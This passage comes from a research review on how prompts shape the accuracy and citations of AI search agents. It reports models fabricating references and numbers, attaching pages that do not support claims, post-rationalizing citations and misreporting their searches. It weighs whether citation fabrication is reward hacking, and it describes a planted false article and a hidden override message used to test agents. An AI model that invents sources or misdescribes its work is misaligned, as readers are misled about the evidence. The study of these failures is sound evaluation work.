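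The table can't show that reading prevented errors, because the weakest model also opened the fewest pages. A second experiment, which used 50 false claims about athletes who had changed clubs in 2026, gives better evidence. With the search list, Google's gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of the 50 false claims and never opened a page. When the researchers put the player's Wikipedia page in the prompt, it accepted none. The figure for gpt-oss-20b fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

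Asking for sources made little difference. When the search version included that request, gemma-4-31b accepted 13 false claims instead of 14, gpt-oss-20b accepted 13 of 48, and Qwen3-8B accepted 16 of 50. The request evidently didn't make these models read their sources more carefully, but it was in the user's message, and a system prompt might have a different effect.

Other prompts asked whether a named document supported a statement and told the model either to quote the exact sentence or to reply "NOT SUPPORTED". With the fixed lists, models asserted that a named document backed a false claim in 49 of 907 cases, or 5%. Invented quotations were too rare to analyse further. When a prompt instead told models to add a citation to a false statement, they supplied one in 48 of 311 cases, or 15%. The difference may arise because the quotation prompt gives models a way to say no, while the citation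 prompt is worded as if the statement were true. The researchers didn't isolate the effect of asking for a quotation.

Reminding the agent of its task may help. In some prompts, the agent had to find one outdated line in a list of facts. Walters and colleagues reran 157 failures on this task, repeating the whole prompt after each page the agent opened, and the agents got 41 right. The researchers didn't rerun the failures without the reminder, so some of the 41 might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

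### Why a correct page can lose

A model may repeat an outdated answer even when given a page with the correct one. Walters and colleagues gave three models a short list of facts that named a footballer's former club, followed by his current Wikipedia page. They then used the models' internal activations to estimate how strongly each model favored the former club and the current one as its answer.

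When gemma-4-31b answered correctly, adding the page raised the new club's score by 19.0 on average and lowered the old club's by 21.2. When it answered wrongly, the page raised the new club's score by only 5.7 and lowered the old club's by 0.5. To correct these failures, an instruction to rely on the page would have to make the model lower the old club's score further.

The researchers observed these scores without altering them, so they haven't shown that weak suppression causes the errors. The list of facts also stated the old club, so the page contradicted another line in the prompt as well as the model's memory. That line may matter a great deal, because gpt-oss-20b repeated the old club in 34 of 57 cases here but accepted only one false claim in 50 when the page was in the prompt without such a list. However, the question was also worded differently in the two tasks.

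### One false article at the top

When retrieved sources disagree, an instruction to rely on them doesn't help an agent choose which to believe. Shah and Ozgur (2026) created such disagreements in *Synthetic Web* with 15,476 invented articles about fictional laws, companies and studies. They removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching, so that agents had to rely on the articles.

Each agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In half the runs, the software placed one false article at the top of the first set of results. In one example, at least four articles give the maximum penalty under a fictional law as $2.5 million, but the false article gives $8.7 million, cites a study that doesn't exist and calls the lower figure a common error.

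The prompt told every agent to "Be skeptical: not every source is reliable" and to compare several sources where possible. That wasn't enough:

| Model | Correct without the planted article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The agents searched only slightly more when they came across the false article. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls with it and 6.45 without. On the penalty question, GPT-4o read the planted article, stopped searching and gave the false figure of $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the false figure. More searching wouldn't have helped in those runs, because GPT-5 already had the evidence.

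People using the same search tool, who were also warned that sources might be false, answered 98% of the questions correctly without the planted article and 93% with it. The sample was only 50 questions, each answered under both conditions, but the results show that the articles contained enough information to find the right answers.

Shah and Ozgur told the agents to be sceptical in every run, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning helped. Accuracy might have been even lower without it. They also put the warning in the user's message and used no system prompt. They suggest requiring agents to find independent confirmation and check for contradictions, but they didn't test this.

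The exact scores may be unreliable. Two more models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly even without the planted article. Yet o4-mini scored 66.2% on a different search test run by Cheng and colleagues, so something about this task or its software may have handicapped it. GPT-5's large drop is harder to dismiss, because it did reasonably well in the same set-up without the false article. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at resisting false information.

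### The price of resisting bad sources

A developer wants an agent to accept a document that corrects its memory and reject one that is wrong. Consider only the questions on which memory and document disagree and one of them is right. Let d be the share on which the document is right, a the rate at which the model accepts a correct document, and r the rate at which it keeps its own correct answer against a wrong one. Its accuracy is then

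d × a + (1 − d) × r.

A model that always follows the document has a = 1 and r = 0, so it is right exactly as often as the document. Raising r improves accuracy only if a doesn't fall too far.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, in its non-thinking mode, on examples with correct, incorrect and conflicting suggestions. Its resistance to incorrect suggestions rose from 0.18 to 0.67, but its acceptance of correct ones fell from 0.92 to 0.65. If the document is right in half of the disagreements, the formula gives 66% accuracy for the trained model and 55% for the original. If the document is right in nine out of ten, the trained model's accuracy is 65% and the original's is 85%. The two are equal when the document is right about 64% of the time, but this break-even point is only a rough illustration because the resistance and acceptance rates combine suggestions from users and documents.

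Telling Qwen3-8B to use only its own knowledge seemed to avoid this trade-off, since it raised the model's resistance without reducing its acceptance of correct suggestions. But that test used common-sense and mathematics questions, whose answers don't go out of date. A model trained before March 2026 that strictly obeyed the instruction would name the wrong chief executive of PayPal.

A document-only rule therefore suits a company whose agent answers from manuals that staff keep accurate. It is riskier on the open web, where anyone can publish a page and try to get it to the top of the search results. Claude's November 2025 prompt makes exceptions for topics that attract unreliable pages. Under Cloudflare's rule about contradictory documents, an agent could report that one page on PayPal's site names Chriss and a later page names Lores, and the user could check the dates.

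## Does requiring citations produce real references or invented ones?

Asking a model for citations tends to produce more invented references when the model can't look anything up. In a controlled comparison of open models, asking for at least two citations raised the share of answers with an invented citation from 34% to 74%. A system prompt may prevent much of this by giving the model something else to write when it has no source.

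A search agent can end up in the same position when its search tool fails, or its documents cover only part of the question, and the system prompt still requires a source after every factual sentence. The agent can then break the rule, say that it lacks a source or write a reference from memory.

### The same questions with and without a request for sources

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to 12 models with openly available weights. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before any model answered. The questions cover US federal court cases, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concern a well-known source, 100 an obscure but real one, and 100 something on which no source exists. For the last group, Naboulsi searched several databases and discarded any question that came close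 to a real work.

The 12 models are checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They come from three training runs, two starting from versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and one from OLMo 2, a model from the research institute Ai2. Each run includes a base model, which has had no post-training, and three post-trained checkpoints. In the first stage of post-training, the model learns to imitate example answers, and in the second it learns to favour answers that graders preferred. The last checkpoint is the released model.

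Every checkpoint answered every question four times, each time with a different ending to the prompt:

- nothing beyond the question itself
- a request for "at least two academic citations" in a standard format
- a request for a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs, with no mention of sources
- a statement that "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation"

Naboulsi used no system prompt, so these instructions all came in the user's message. The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations. Software looked for each one in databases of papers and court cases, and a judge model with web search rechecked those it couldn't confirm. A real work with a slightly wrong year or a misspelled author counted as real. A reference counted as fabricated if no such work existed or if it mixed up two works, such as one paper's title with another's authors. An answer counted as fabricating if it contained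 at least one such reference.

Asking for citations raised the share of answers containing fabrications from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models. In base models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%. These estimates come from a statistical model that gives each type of question equal weight. The raw percentages show the same pattern, rising from 39.5% to 68.9% in post-trained models and falling from 15.8% to 2.5% in base models.

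When asked for citations, the base models mostly stopped citing because they hadn't been trained to follow instructions, not because they were being more careful. Across all four prompts, the OLMo base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the released version.

The 34% starting point is high because many of the questions are about sources. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 3,030 answers from ten commercial models without asking for references, and found no formal citations in any of them. Naser's software used strict criteria to identify citations in these answers, so it may have missed informal mentions. Still, a user who asks an ordinary question and doesn't mention sources will probably see few invented references.

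### A longer answer, or permission to leave a source out

Asking for citations might also make answers longer, which leaves more room for references. Naboulsi tested this with the three-paragraph prompt. In post-trained models, 45% of answers to that prompt contained fabrications, 28 percentage points lower than with the request for citations. Naboulsi had decided in advance that a gap of less than 5 points would not count as support for an effect specific to citations. Length therefore accounts for some of the increase in these models, but not most of it.

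This may not be true of commercial models. In an earlier pilot with one of Anthropic's Haiku models, the request for a long answer had the larger effect instead. It multiplied the odds of fabrication by 6.25, while the request for citations multiplied them by 2.79.

The table below sorts the answers from all 12 checkpoints into three groups. The percentages are approximate because they combine several of Naboulsi's published rates, and the middle column includes a few answers whose citations nobody could check.

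| Prompt ending | No citation | Citations, none fabricated | At least one fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 32% | 34% | 33% |
| Two citations requested | 33% | 14% | 52% |
| Long answer requested | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| Uncertainty permitted | 68% | 21% | 11% |

Asking for citations increased the average number in answers that had any, from about 1.3 to 2.2, but didn't increase the share of answers that cited something. With more citations per answer, more of the answers contained a bad one. A developer who adds this instruction to get better-sourced answers could end up with fewer answers whose references are all real.

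Permitting uncertainty cut fabrication by two-thirds, mainly because the models cited less often. Among the answers that still had citations, the share with a fabricated one also fell, from about half to about a third. But answers with only sound citations became less common too. The effect of the permission varied widely between checkpoints. This prompt was specifically about sources, so the results don't show what a general permission to say "I don't know" would do.

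The effects also depend on whether a source exists. These are the shares of answers with a fabrication, again for all 12 checkpoints together:

| What the question concerns | Question alone | Two citations requested | Long answer requested | Uncertainty permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known source | 16% | 45% | 14% | 11% |
| An obscure source | 29% | 51% | 30% | 8% |
| No existing source | 55% | 61% | 68% | 14% |

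Asking for citations increased fabrication most on questions that had a well-known source. One possible reason is that the prompt asked for at least two citations, so a model that could cite one real source still had to supply another. On questions with no source, models fabricated in more than half of their answers even when they weren't asked for citations, which left less room for an increase.

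### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi asked whether fabricated references are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track. Graders who compare answers during training may prefer one that looks well sourced, and checking every reference takes a lot of work, so a model could earn a high score by inventing references.

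If so, Naboulsi predicted, post-training should increase fabrication most on questions about obscure sources, which exist but which the model is unlikely to have memorised. A simple lack of knowledge should affect questions about obscure and nonexistent sources alike, because a model probably can't recall an obscure source any better than one that doesn't exist.

Fabrication rose about as steeply on well-known sources as on obscure ones, where it went from about 5% in base models to 57% in the released models. Each stage of training multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 2.4. For obscure sources there was an extra factor of 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.21, so there may have been no extra increase.

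Naboulsi had planned to test 23 checkpoints but tested only 12, so the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. After finding this shortfall, Naboulsi added three of the missing checkpoints, which raised the chance to 83%. The extra factor was then 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

The added checkpoints confirmed that asking for citations increases fabrication in post-trained models, where the rate rose from 35% to 75%. Qwen2.5-72B's base version was an exception to the fall in fabrication among base models. Its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much like a post-trained model's, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

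Most of the increase came early in post-training. Across all four prompts, the OLMo base model fabricated in 3% of its answers. This rose to 34% after training on example answers and 49% after training on graders' preferences, and stayed at 49% in the released version.

The percentages are less certain than the direction of the effects. Naboulsi worked alone and was the only person who labelled citations by hand to test the checking process. On a sample of 150, the process agreed with those labels about 72% of the time, after weighting. Calling every citation real would have agreed 55% of the time. Naboulsi also found that the databases had wrongly confirmed 8 of 20 citations, and then had thousands more rechecked. Without that correction, the rise in post-trained models is from 32% to 57%, and the gap between asking for citations and asking for length is 13 points instead of 28.

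Partway through the work, the judge model also became more likely to label citations as fabricated. Most of Naboulsi's tests found no sign that this change affected the four prompts differently. One test suggested that it affected the prompt permitting uncertainty differently, so the results for that prompt are less reliable than the others. The main study included no commercial models, and its largest model had 72 billion parameters.

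### Obeying the dates and inventing the papers

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave four models 144 questions, such as what evidence supports a particular claim. None of the models could search. The researchers always asked for a paragraph with citations and a reference list, but varied the other instructions.

The plain prompt asked for five references. A second required them to be from a given range of years. A third asked for a survey of several approaches with eight references, and a fourth told the model not to claim access to documents it had memorised. A fifth combined all three constraints. The models produced 17,443 citations across the five prompts.

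Software compared each citation with records in two scholarly databases and scored the best match:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each part runs from 0 to 1. A citation counted as real if it scored 0.85 or more, fabricated if it scored below 0.60, and unresolved if it scored in between. A citation with a real title and the right year and journal but entirely wrong authors would score 0.80 and be unresolved. The table shows the share of citations that the software confirmed.

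| Model | Plain request | Date range | Survey | No claim of access | All three constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

The date range did the most harm of any single constraint, even though the models almost always followed it. Only 1.5% of Claude Sonnet's citations fell outside the range, and the model still supplied the five references requested, but the share that the software could confirm dropped from nearly two in five to about one in eight. A developer who checked only the dates and the number of references would have concluded that the instruction worked.

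Some of these citations might be real older papers with their dates changed to fit, but that can't account for most of the decline. A changed date lowers a citation's score and can move it from confirmed to unresolved. Claude Sonnet's unresolved share rose by only 7 points, while its fabricated share rose by 19, from 15.7% to 34.7%.

The true fabrication rates are probably higher. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 citations by hand and found that 16 of the 35 unresolved ones were fabricated and 4 were real, but they couldn't settle the other 15. If those proportions hold for Claude Sonnet, it fabricated roughly 37% of its references under the plain request and 59% under the date range.

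In the survey results, asking for more references didn't always lower their quality. Claude Sonnet gave eight references instead of five, and the confirmed share rose, possibly because a survey gives a model more freedom to choose well-known works. The confirmed share fell for the two small open models.

All the date ranges ended in 2025, and half covered five years or less, so they required papers the models were least likely to know. Naser tested the same idea by asking ten models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references. Every model fabricated more of the recent ones. The overall fabrication rates were 74.1% for recent references and 55.0% for seminal ones, though these must come from a subset of the data, because the rate for the whole audit was about 42%.

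Fabrication rates also varied widely between models. Over the whole audit, 11.4% of GPT-5 mini's references were fabricated, compared with 56.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Newer versions weren't always better: Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 (48.8%), while GPT-5 mini did far better than GPT-4o mini (45.3%). Naser counted every citation without a close match as fabricated, but when another model checked 75 of these, it classified 8 as real.

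### Unsupported claims instead of invented references

Removing a citation requirement doesn't necessarily make an answer more accurate. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, unsupported claims were the more common error.

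That is a small sample, averaging nine documents per system. But it points to a problem with measuring only fabricated references, since a model can bring that number to zero by making the same doubtful claims without citing anything. Readers may then be worse off, because they could at least have checked a false reference.

A model can write confidently without sources even when the prompt demands citations. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) asked GPT-4o mini for a section on earlier research covering six topics, with at least one citation for each, and gave it papers on only four of them. It invented no references, but it wrote confidently about the other two topics without citing any sources.

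### A rule for marking the gap

Jha and colleagues tested Paper Pilot, their system for helping researchers draft scientific papers. They prepared three writing tasks, each with four real papers from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. They ran each task under two system prompts and kept the user's message the same.

The ordinary system prompt asked for polished, well-cited prose and let the model use any literature it knew. The restrictive one told the model to use only the supplied papers and never cite another work, "even if you are certain it exists". If the papers didn't cover a topic, the model had to insert a marker that began with "TBD" (to be determined) and described the missing evidence. The prompt also stated that these markers were acceptable in a draft but outside citations were not.

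GPT-4o mini wrote ten drafts of each task under each prompt, and GPT-5.2 wrote five.

| Model | System prompt | Fabricated citations | Uncovered topics marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Restrictive | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | Ordinary | 34 of 135 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | Restrictive | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

Under the restrictive prompt, neither model fabricated any of the 168 citations, and together they marked 88 of the 90 gaps. The true fabrication rates could still be above zero, since the 95% confidence intervals reach about 3% for GPT-4o mini and 6% for GPT-5.2. These upper limits may be too low because the calculation treats every citation as independent, while the models drafted the same three tasks repeatedly and could cite only four papers in each.

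Of GPT-5.2's 135 citations under the ordinary prompt, 60 were to supplied papers, 41 were to other real papers and 34 were fabricated, so nearly half of the references it added from memory were false. Most of the false ones paired a real arXiv number with the wrong authors or year. The restrictive prompt eliminated the fabricated references but also prevented the model from citing real papers from memory. That is reasonable when nobody will check the references, but it may not suit a researcher who wants suggestions for further reading.

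GPT-4o mini fabricated no references without the rule, so the rule couldn't reduce fabrication. It did let readers see where evidence was lacking.

Jha and colleagues tested their own system, but this matters less than it might because no person or judge model had to decide which drafts were better. Software scored them by looking up every arXiv number. The researchers still chose the tasks and wrote both prompts, and the restrictive prompt was a condensed version of Paper Pilot's rules. They tested only two OpenAI models and didn't check whether the cited papers supported the sentences next to them.

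The restrictive system prompt conflicted with the user's demand for a citation on every topic, and the models followed the system prompt. They followed it less reliably when the user persisted. In a test that the researchers call preliminary, the user replied that the editor wouldn't accept markers and wanted real citations. GPT-4o mini then broke the rule on 26 of the 36 topics that the supplied papers didn't cover, and GPT-5.2 on 2 of 24. Only four of GPT-4o mini's new citations were fabricated, so most seem to have been to real papers outside the supplied set. Neither model broke the rule when Jha and colleagues instead hid among the papers a false message that the restriction no longer applied.

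A similar rule worked less well for numbers. In another preliminary test, which used artificial data, each task asked for two results that the supplied data didn't contain, such as how long a computation took. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o mini invented numbers for all 60 of these results. When told to use only the supplied data and mark any gaps, it still invented 16. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's invented numbers from 22 of 30 to none.

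The restrictive prompt combined bans on outside papers and invention with a marker for gaps and a statement that markers were acceptable. Jha and colleagues didn't test these separately, so we don't know which mattered. The marker may have helped, because a ban alone leaves the model with no acceptable way to handle a topic that needs a citation. A developer could add a line such as "If no document supports a point, write [no source found] and say what is missing."

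### Three explanations

One explanation for fabricated references is that a model invents a plausible-looking paper when it can't recall a suitable one. This fits the date ranges and Naser's comparison of recent and older works, where models did worst on the papers they were least likely to have learned about. It also fits the high rate of fabrication on Naboulsi's questions with no source.

But missing knowledge can't explain why the same model, given the same question, fabricates more with one prompt than with another, since its knowledge is the same both times. Missing knowledge helps explain why a reference the model writes is false, but not why the model writes one instead of leaving a gap.

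The model may also contain some information about which references are false. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of one small post-trained model. Given one fabricated and one real citation, the classifier would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. These results suggest that the model's activations differ between fabricated and real references, but they don't show that the model can use this difference to recognize or avoid false ones.

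Another explanation is that training rewards answers for looking well supported. Naboulsi found some evidence that this could happen, using a simple program that scored answers on the number and form of their citations without checking whether the citations existed. The program scored the released OLMo model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs, but this advantage almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations. A grader who counts references would therefore favour a model that supplies more of them, even if some were invented.

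That argument is about what a reward could do, and the developers of these models didn't use this program as their reward. Half of the program's training examples came from base models and half from post-trained ones, so it may simply have learned to tell the two apart. The failed prediction and the large rise in fabrication before preference training began both count against the reward explanation. However, the example answers could also have taught the habit if they were full of references that the model had no way of knowing.

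Plain instruction-following doesn't require such a reward. A post-trained model asked for two citations supplies two. This explains why three of the four base models mostly ignored the request, why Claude Sonnet kept giving five references with dates in the right range, and why a different instruction could eliminate the false references in Paper Pilot.

Under this explanation, some of the increase occurs simply because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a false one. If each citation independently has a 40% chance of being false, an answer with one citation has a 40% chance of containing a false one, while an answer with two has a 64% chance. When Naboulsi adjusted the results from all 15 checkpoints for the number of citations, the difference in how base and post-trained models responded to the request became much smaller but didn't disappear.

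The simplest explanation for prompts having such large effects is that models follow instructions, but explaining why so many of the resulting references are false also requires that models lack the relevant knowledge. The evidence for a specific reward is weaker. Naboulsi answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven". The explanations also overlap, because developers may reward a model for following instructions, and a grader who sees the two requested citations may give full marks without looking them up.

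### Experiments that would separate them

The clearest way to test the reward explanation would be to change only the reward. Researchers could train three copies of one base model on the same examples, then reward the first for the number of citations, the second for citing works that exist, and the third without regard to citations. If fabrication rose only in the first copy, the reward would be the cause. If it rose equally in all three, instruction-following would be the better explanation. Naboulsi names an experiment of this kind as the next step.

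To test whether missing knowledge explains invented references, researchers could ask a model many times for papers on a topic and check which ones it can cite correctly. They could then request fewer papers than that, and later more. If the model invented references only when the request exceeded the number it could cite correctly, that would support the explanation. If it invented them even when asked for fewer, missing knowledge could not be the only cause.

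An easier test would ask for two citations but let the model write "no source known" in place of either. Naboulsi's prompt permitted uncertainty but didn't request citations. Jha and colleagues did both, but they also supplied papers and banned all others. If a model invents references only because it was told to give two, it should use the alternative. If it kept inventing them, that would suggest a tendency learned in training, or that it can't tell which of its references are false.

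Researchers should run that test with the instruction in the system prompt as well as in the user's message. Naboulsi studied requests for citations, as did Zhao and colleagues, but neither study compared the two positions. We therefore don't know yet how large the effect is when a developer writes "always cite your sources" in a system prompt.

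## After a search, can a reader trust the citations and the agent's account of what it did?

A search agent's citations usually lead to real pages, but those pages don't always support the sentences that cite them. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with search and found that about three citations in ten led to a page with little or no support for the claim. Even a page that does support the claim may not be where the agent got it, because models sometimes answer from memory and then attach a page that matches. An agent can also misreport its searches, so a log of its tool calls is better evidence of what it did than its own account.

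### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Suppose an agent answers the question about the central bank with five claims:

| Claim | Page cited | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank held its rate at 4% on Thursday | The bank's statement | Yes |
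| (same claim) | A news article from the day before | No |
| Two of the nine committee members voted for a cut | The bank's statement | Yes |
| Inflation was 2.6% in August | The statistics office's release | Yes |
| Most economists expect a cut in November | None | |
| Mortgage rates won't fall before then | None | |

Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75%. Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60%. If the agent dropped the citation to the news article, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay the same.

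An answer can score perfectly on precision and still lack a citation for the fact the user asked about. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved text. A user asks how long a character called Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer puts two citations after the word "novel" and three after the title, but none after "three months". If all five citations lead to pages about the novel, precision is 100%.

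Neither measure covers whether the cited page is accurate, up to date or an appropriate source. An agent that faithfully repeats a bad medical blog can score 100% on both.

### Ten models and a two-sentence prompt

Seo and colleagues took 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, with 400 from each of 28 communities. They chose subjects where answering takes expertise and companies have a reason to influence the answer, such as medicine, law, personal finance and home repair. They sent each question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity within the same 15 days in spring 2026.

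The two-sentence system prompt told the model that it was a search-augmented language model and that it should use the search tool and give an accurate, comprehensive answer. It didn't mention citations, because the researchers wanted to see what each model did by default. Their results therefore show what developers can expect if they write no citation rules, but not whether such rules would help.

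The researchers then downloaded the cited pages and had a judge model, GPT-4o mini, assess 761,495 citations in three ways:

| Measure | What counts as a failure | Share of citations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The claim isn't on the page, or the page has only loosely related material | 30.6% |
| Suitability | The type of source isn't credible enough for the subject, such as a personal blog on medicine | 27.1% |
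| Alignment | The page's purpose conflicts with what the user needs, such as a sales page cited for a plain fact | 5.1% |

From the published overlaps, about 53% of citations failed on at least one measure. Only 0.42% failed on all three.

In most fidelity failures, the judge couldn't find the main claim anywhere on the cited page. This was true of 24.5% of all citations. Seo and colleagues call these citations "fabricated", but the pages exist, unlike the references that models make up when they don't search.

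The 30.6% leaves out some serious errors. In 1.1% of citations the page contradicted the claim, and in 7.1% the answer exaggerated what the page said, for example by dropping a "may". Both pass the researchers' threshold. Precision was 61.2% if only full support counts.

Suitability is more a matter of opinion. The researchers scored each type of source for each subject, and panels of specialists largely agreed with the scores. A wiki or forum gets the top score for programming and the bottom score for medicine. But the scores depend on the type of source, not the individual page, so a careful blog by a hospital doctor fails while an outdated government page passes. Failures were more common on medical, legal and financial pages (38.3%) than on others (21.1%).

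### Comparing the models

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had opposite weaknesses. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official sources and only 8.0% of its citations were unsuitable, but 42.3% failed on fidelity. Claude Haiku failed on fidelity in 12.3% and on suitability in 30.1%, and nearly a third of its citations were to blogs or social media. On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, so a reader couldn't have told from the answers alone that the Claude models cited the US National Institutes of Health while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

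The fidelity gap between companies may come partly from how the researchers extracted the text. OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity mark citations inside the answer, so the researchers took a window of two sentences around each mark. That window can include a sentence the cited page wasn't meant to support, which would make these models look worse.

For Anthropic and Google, Seo and colleagues used fields that the API returns, including one called "cited_text". In Anthropic's search tool, this field seems to contain text from the cited page, not from Claude's answer. If the judge scored that text, it was comparing the page with itself, and Claude's low failure rate would mean little. The researchers describe the text they scored as part of the answer, so they may have avoided this problem, but their description isn't clear enough to be sure.

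Comparisons within one company are safer, since the extraction method was the same. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on fidelity in 18.0% of citations, compared with 34.1% for its ordinary model. The reasoning model also cited half as many pages. xAI's reasoning and ordinary versions differed by at most about two percentage points on every measure. Larger models did little better than smaller ones from the same company.

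Failures add up over a whole answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on fidelity in 13.1% of citations but gave 12.7 citations per answer on average, and 62.9% of its answers had at least one such failure. If every answer had 12.7 citations and each failed independently, the share would be

1 − 0.869¹²·⁷ ≈ 83%.

The real figure is lower, either because bad citations tend to cluster in the same answers or because some answers have far fewer citations than others. The share of answers with at least one of the three kinds of failure ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku to 96.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast in reasoning mode.

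Asking for more citations may not help. Answers with more than 20 citations had a lower fidelity failure rate than those with one to five (28.2% vs. 33.7%) but a higher suitability failure rate (31.7% vs. 22.4%). The number of citations wasn't randomly assigned, so these differences may come from the models or the questions.

The researchers could download only 58.3% of the cited URLs. Forums and blogs blocked them most often, so the true rate of unsuitable sources is probably higher. The researchers call all their rates lower bounds, but that is less convincing for fidelity. If the crawler missed part of a page, or the page changed after the model read it, the judge would find no support for a claim that the original page supported. The judge seems adequate, as it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of 200 test cases.

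Depending on the model, between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations led to pages that nobody could open. The rate was above 14% for both Google models. One model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, an excellent source for the question, at an address the government had shut down months earlier.

### Claims without a citation

Seo and colleagues started from citations, so their study can't show which claims an answer leaves uncited. In the Max Planck study, Amani and colleagues split each answer into single claims. They looked for support for each claim first in the citation right after it, then in the answer's other citations, and then in search results that the answer never cited.

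The citation right after a claim supported it in 30 to 46% of cases, depending on the model and whether the answer came from an app or a controlled run. This low figure is close to a measure of recall. A reader who checked all the links in the answer would find support for some of the remaining claims.

In answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by search results that the answer didn't cite. At 53%, uncited pages supported more claims than the adjacent citations did. That figure is probably for Grok's app, whose answers cited an average of 0.7 pages out of about 41 search results. Readers can't trace these claims to their source from the answer, even though the agent had it.

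The remaining claims, upwards of 15 to 20%, matched no page that the search returned. These are the ones a reader should worry about most. In the controlled runs, another judge model with web access scored claims for factuality out of 5:

| Where the researchers found support | GPT-5.3-chat | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The citation right after the claim | 3.47 | 3.00 | 3.41 |
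| Another citation in the answer | 3.07 | 3.08 | 3.23 |
| A search result the answer didn't cite | 2.88 | 2.94 | 3.11 |
| No page found | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.86 |

Claims with no supporting page scored lowest for every model, but the gap is much smaller for Claude than for GPT-5.3-chat, and Claude's uncertainty ranges for cited and unsourced claims overlap slightly. Some claims counted as unsourced may have had a source that the researchers couldn't download. They tested their method for finding support on only 30 examples, where it agreed with human annotators 93% of the time.

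As mentioned earlier, the study classed 1 to 2% of cited addresses as hallucinated. In the donated chats there were 3,482 such addresses, but the search tool had returned 3,387 of them, so the agents had copied nearly all of them from their search results. Some of the pages may have vanished before anyone archived them, or the search tool may have supplied a bad address. Either way, the reader gets a dead link that an instruction not to invent sources wouldn't have prevented.

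### Correct citations that are unfaithful

A citation can support its claim and still mislead a reader about where the claim came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the page supports the claim. They call it faithful only if the model also retrieved that page and the page had a causal effect on the claim.

The researchers give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model might read a page that names Berlin and answer from it. Or it might answer from memory, then look for a page that agrees and cite that one. They call this post-rationalization. The reader sees the same answer and citation either way, so checking whether the page supports the claim can't reveal which happened.

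A cited page can support an answer without having affected it, in which case the model would have answered the same way whatever the page said. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to confirm that Berlin is the capital of Germany, because the page does confirm it. The case for caring about faithfulness, meaning whether the answer was actually based on the page, is stronger when the evidence is hard to read or might have changed. Wallat and colleagues argue that in medicine and law, checking a source may take a detailed understanding of the document, so readers are more likely to trust the citation without checking it.

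#### Moving a citation with four words

Wallat and colleagues tested for this by copying words from an answer into a passage that the model hadn't used, then asking again to see whether the citation moved. They reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with better controls on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

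The researchers' prompt gave the model five passages and told it to use only those, end every sentence with exactly one citation and reply "I don't know" if the passages weren't enough. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" from its answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. When they ran the question again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary.

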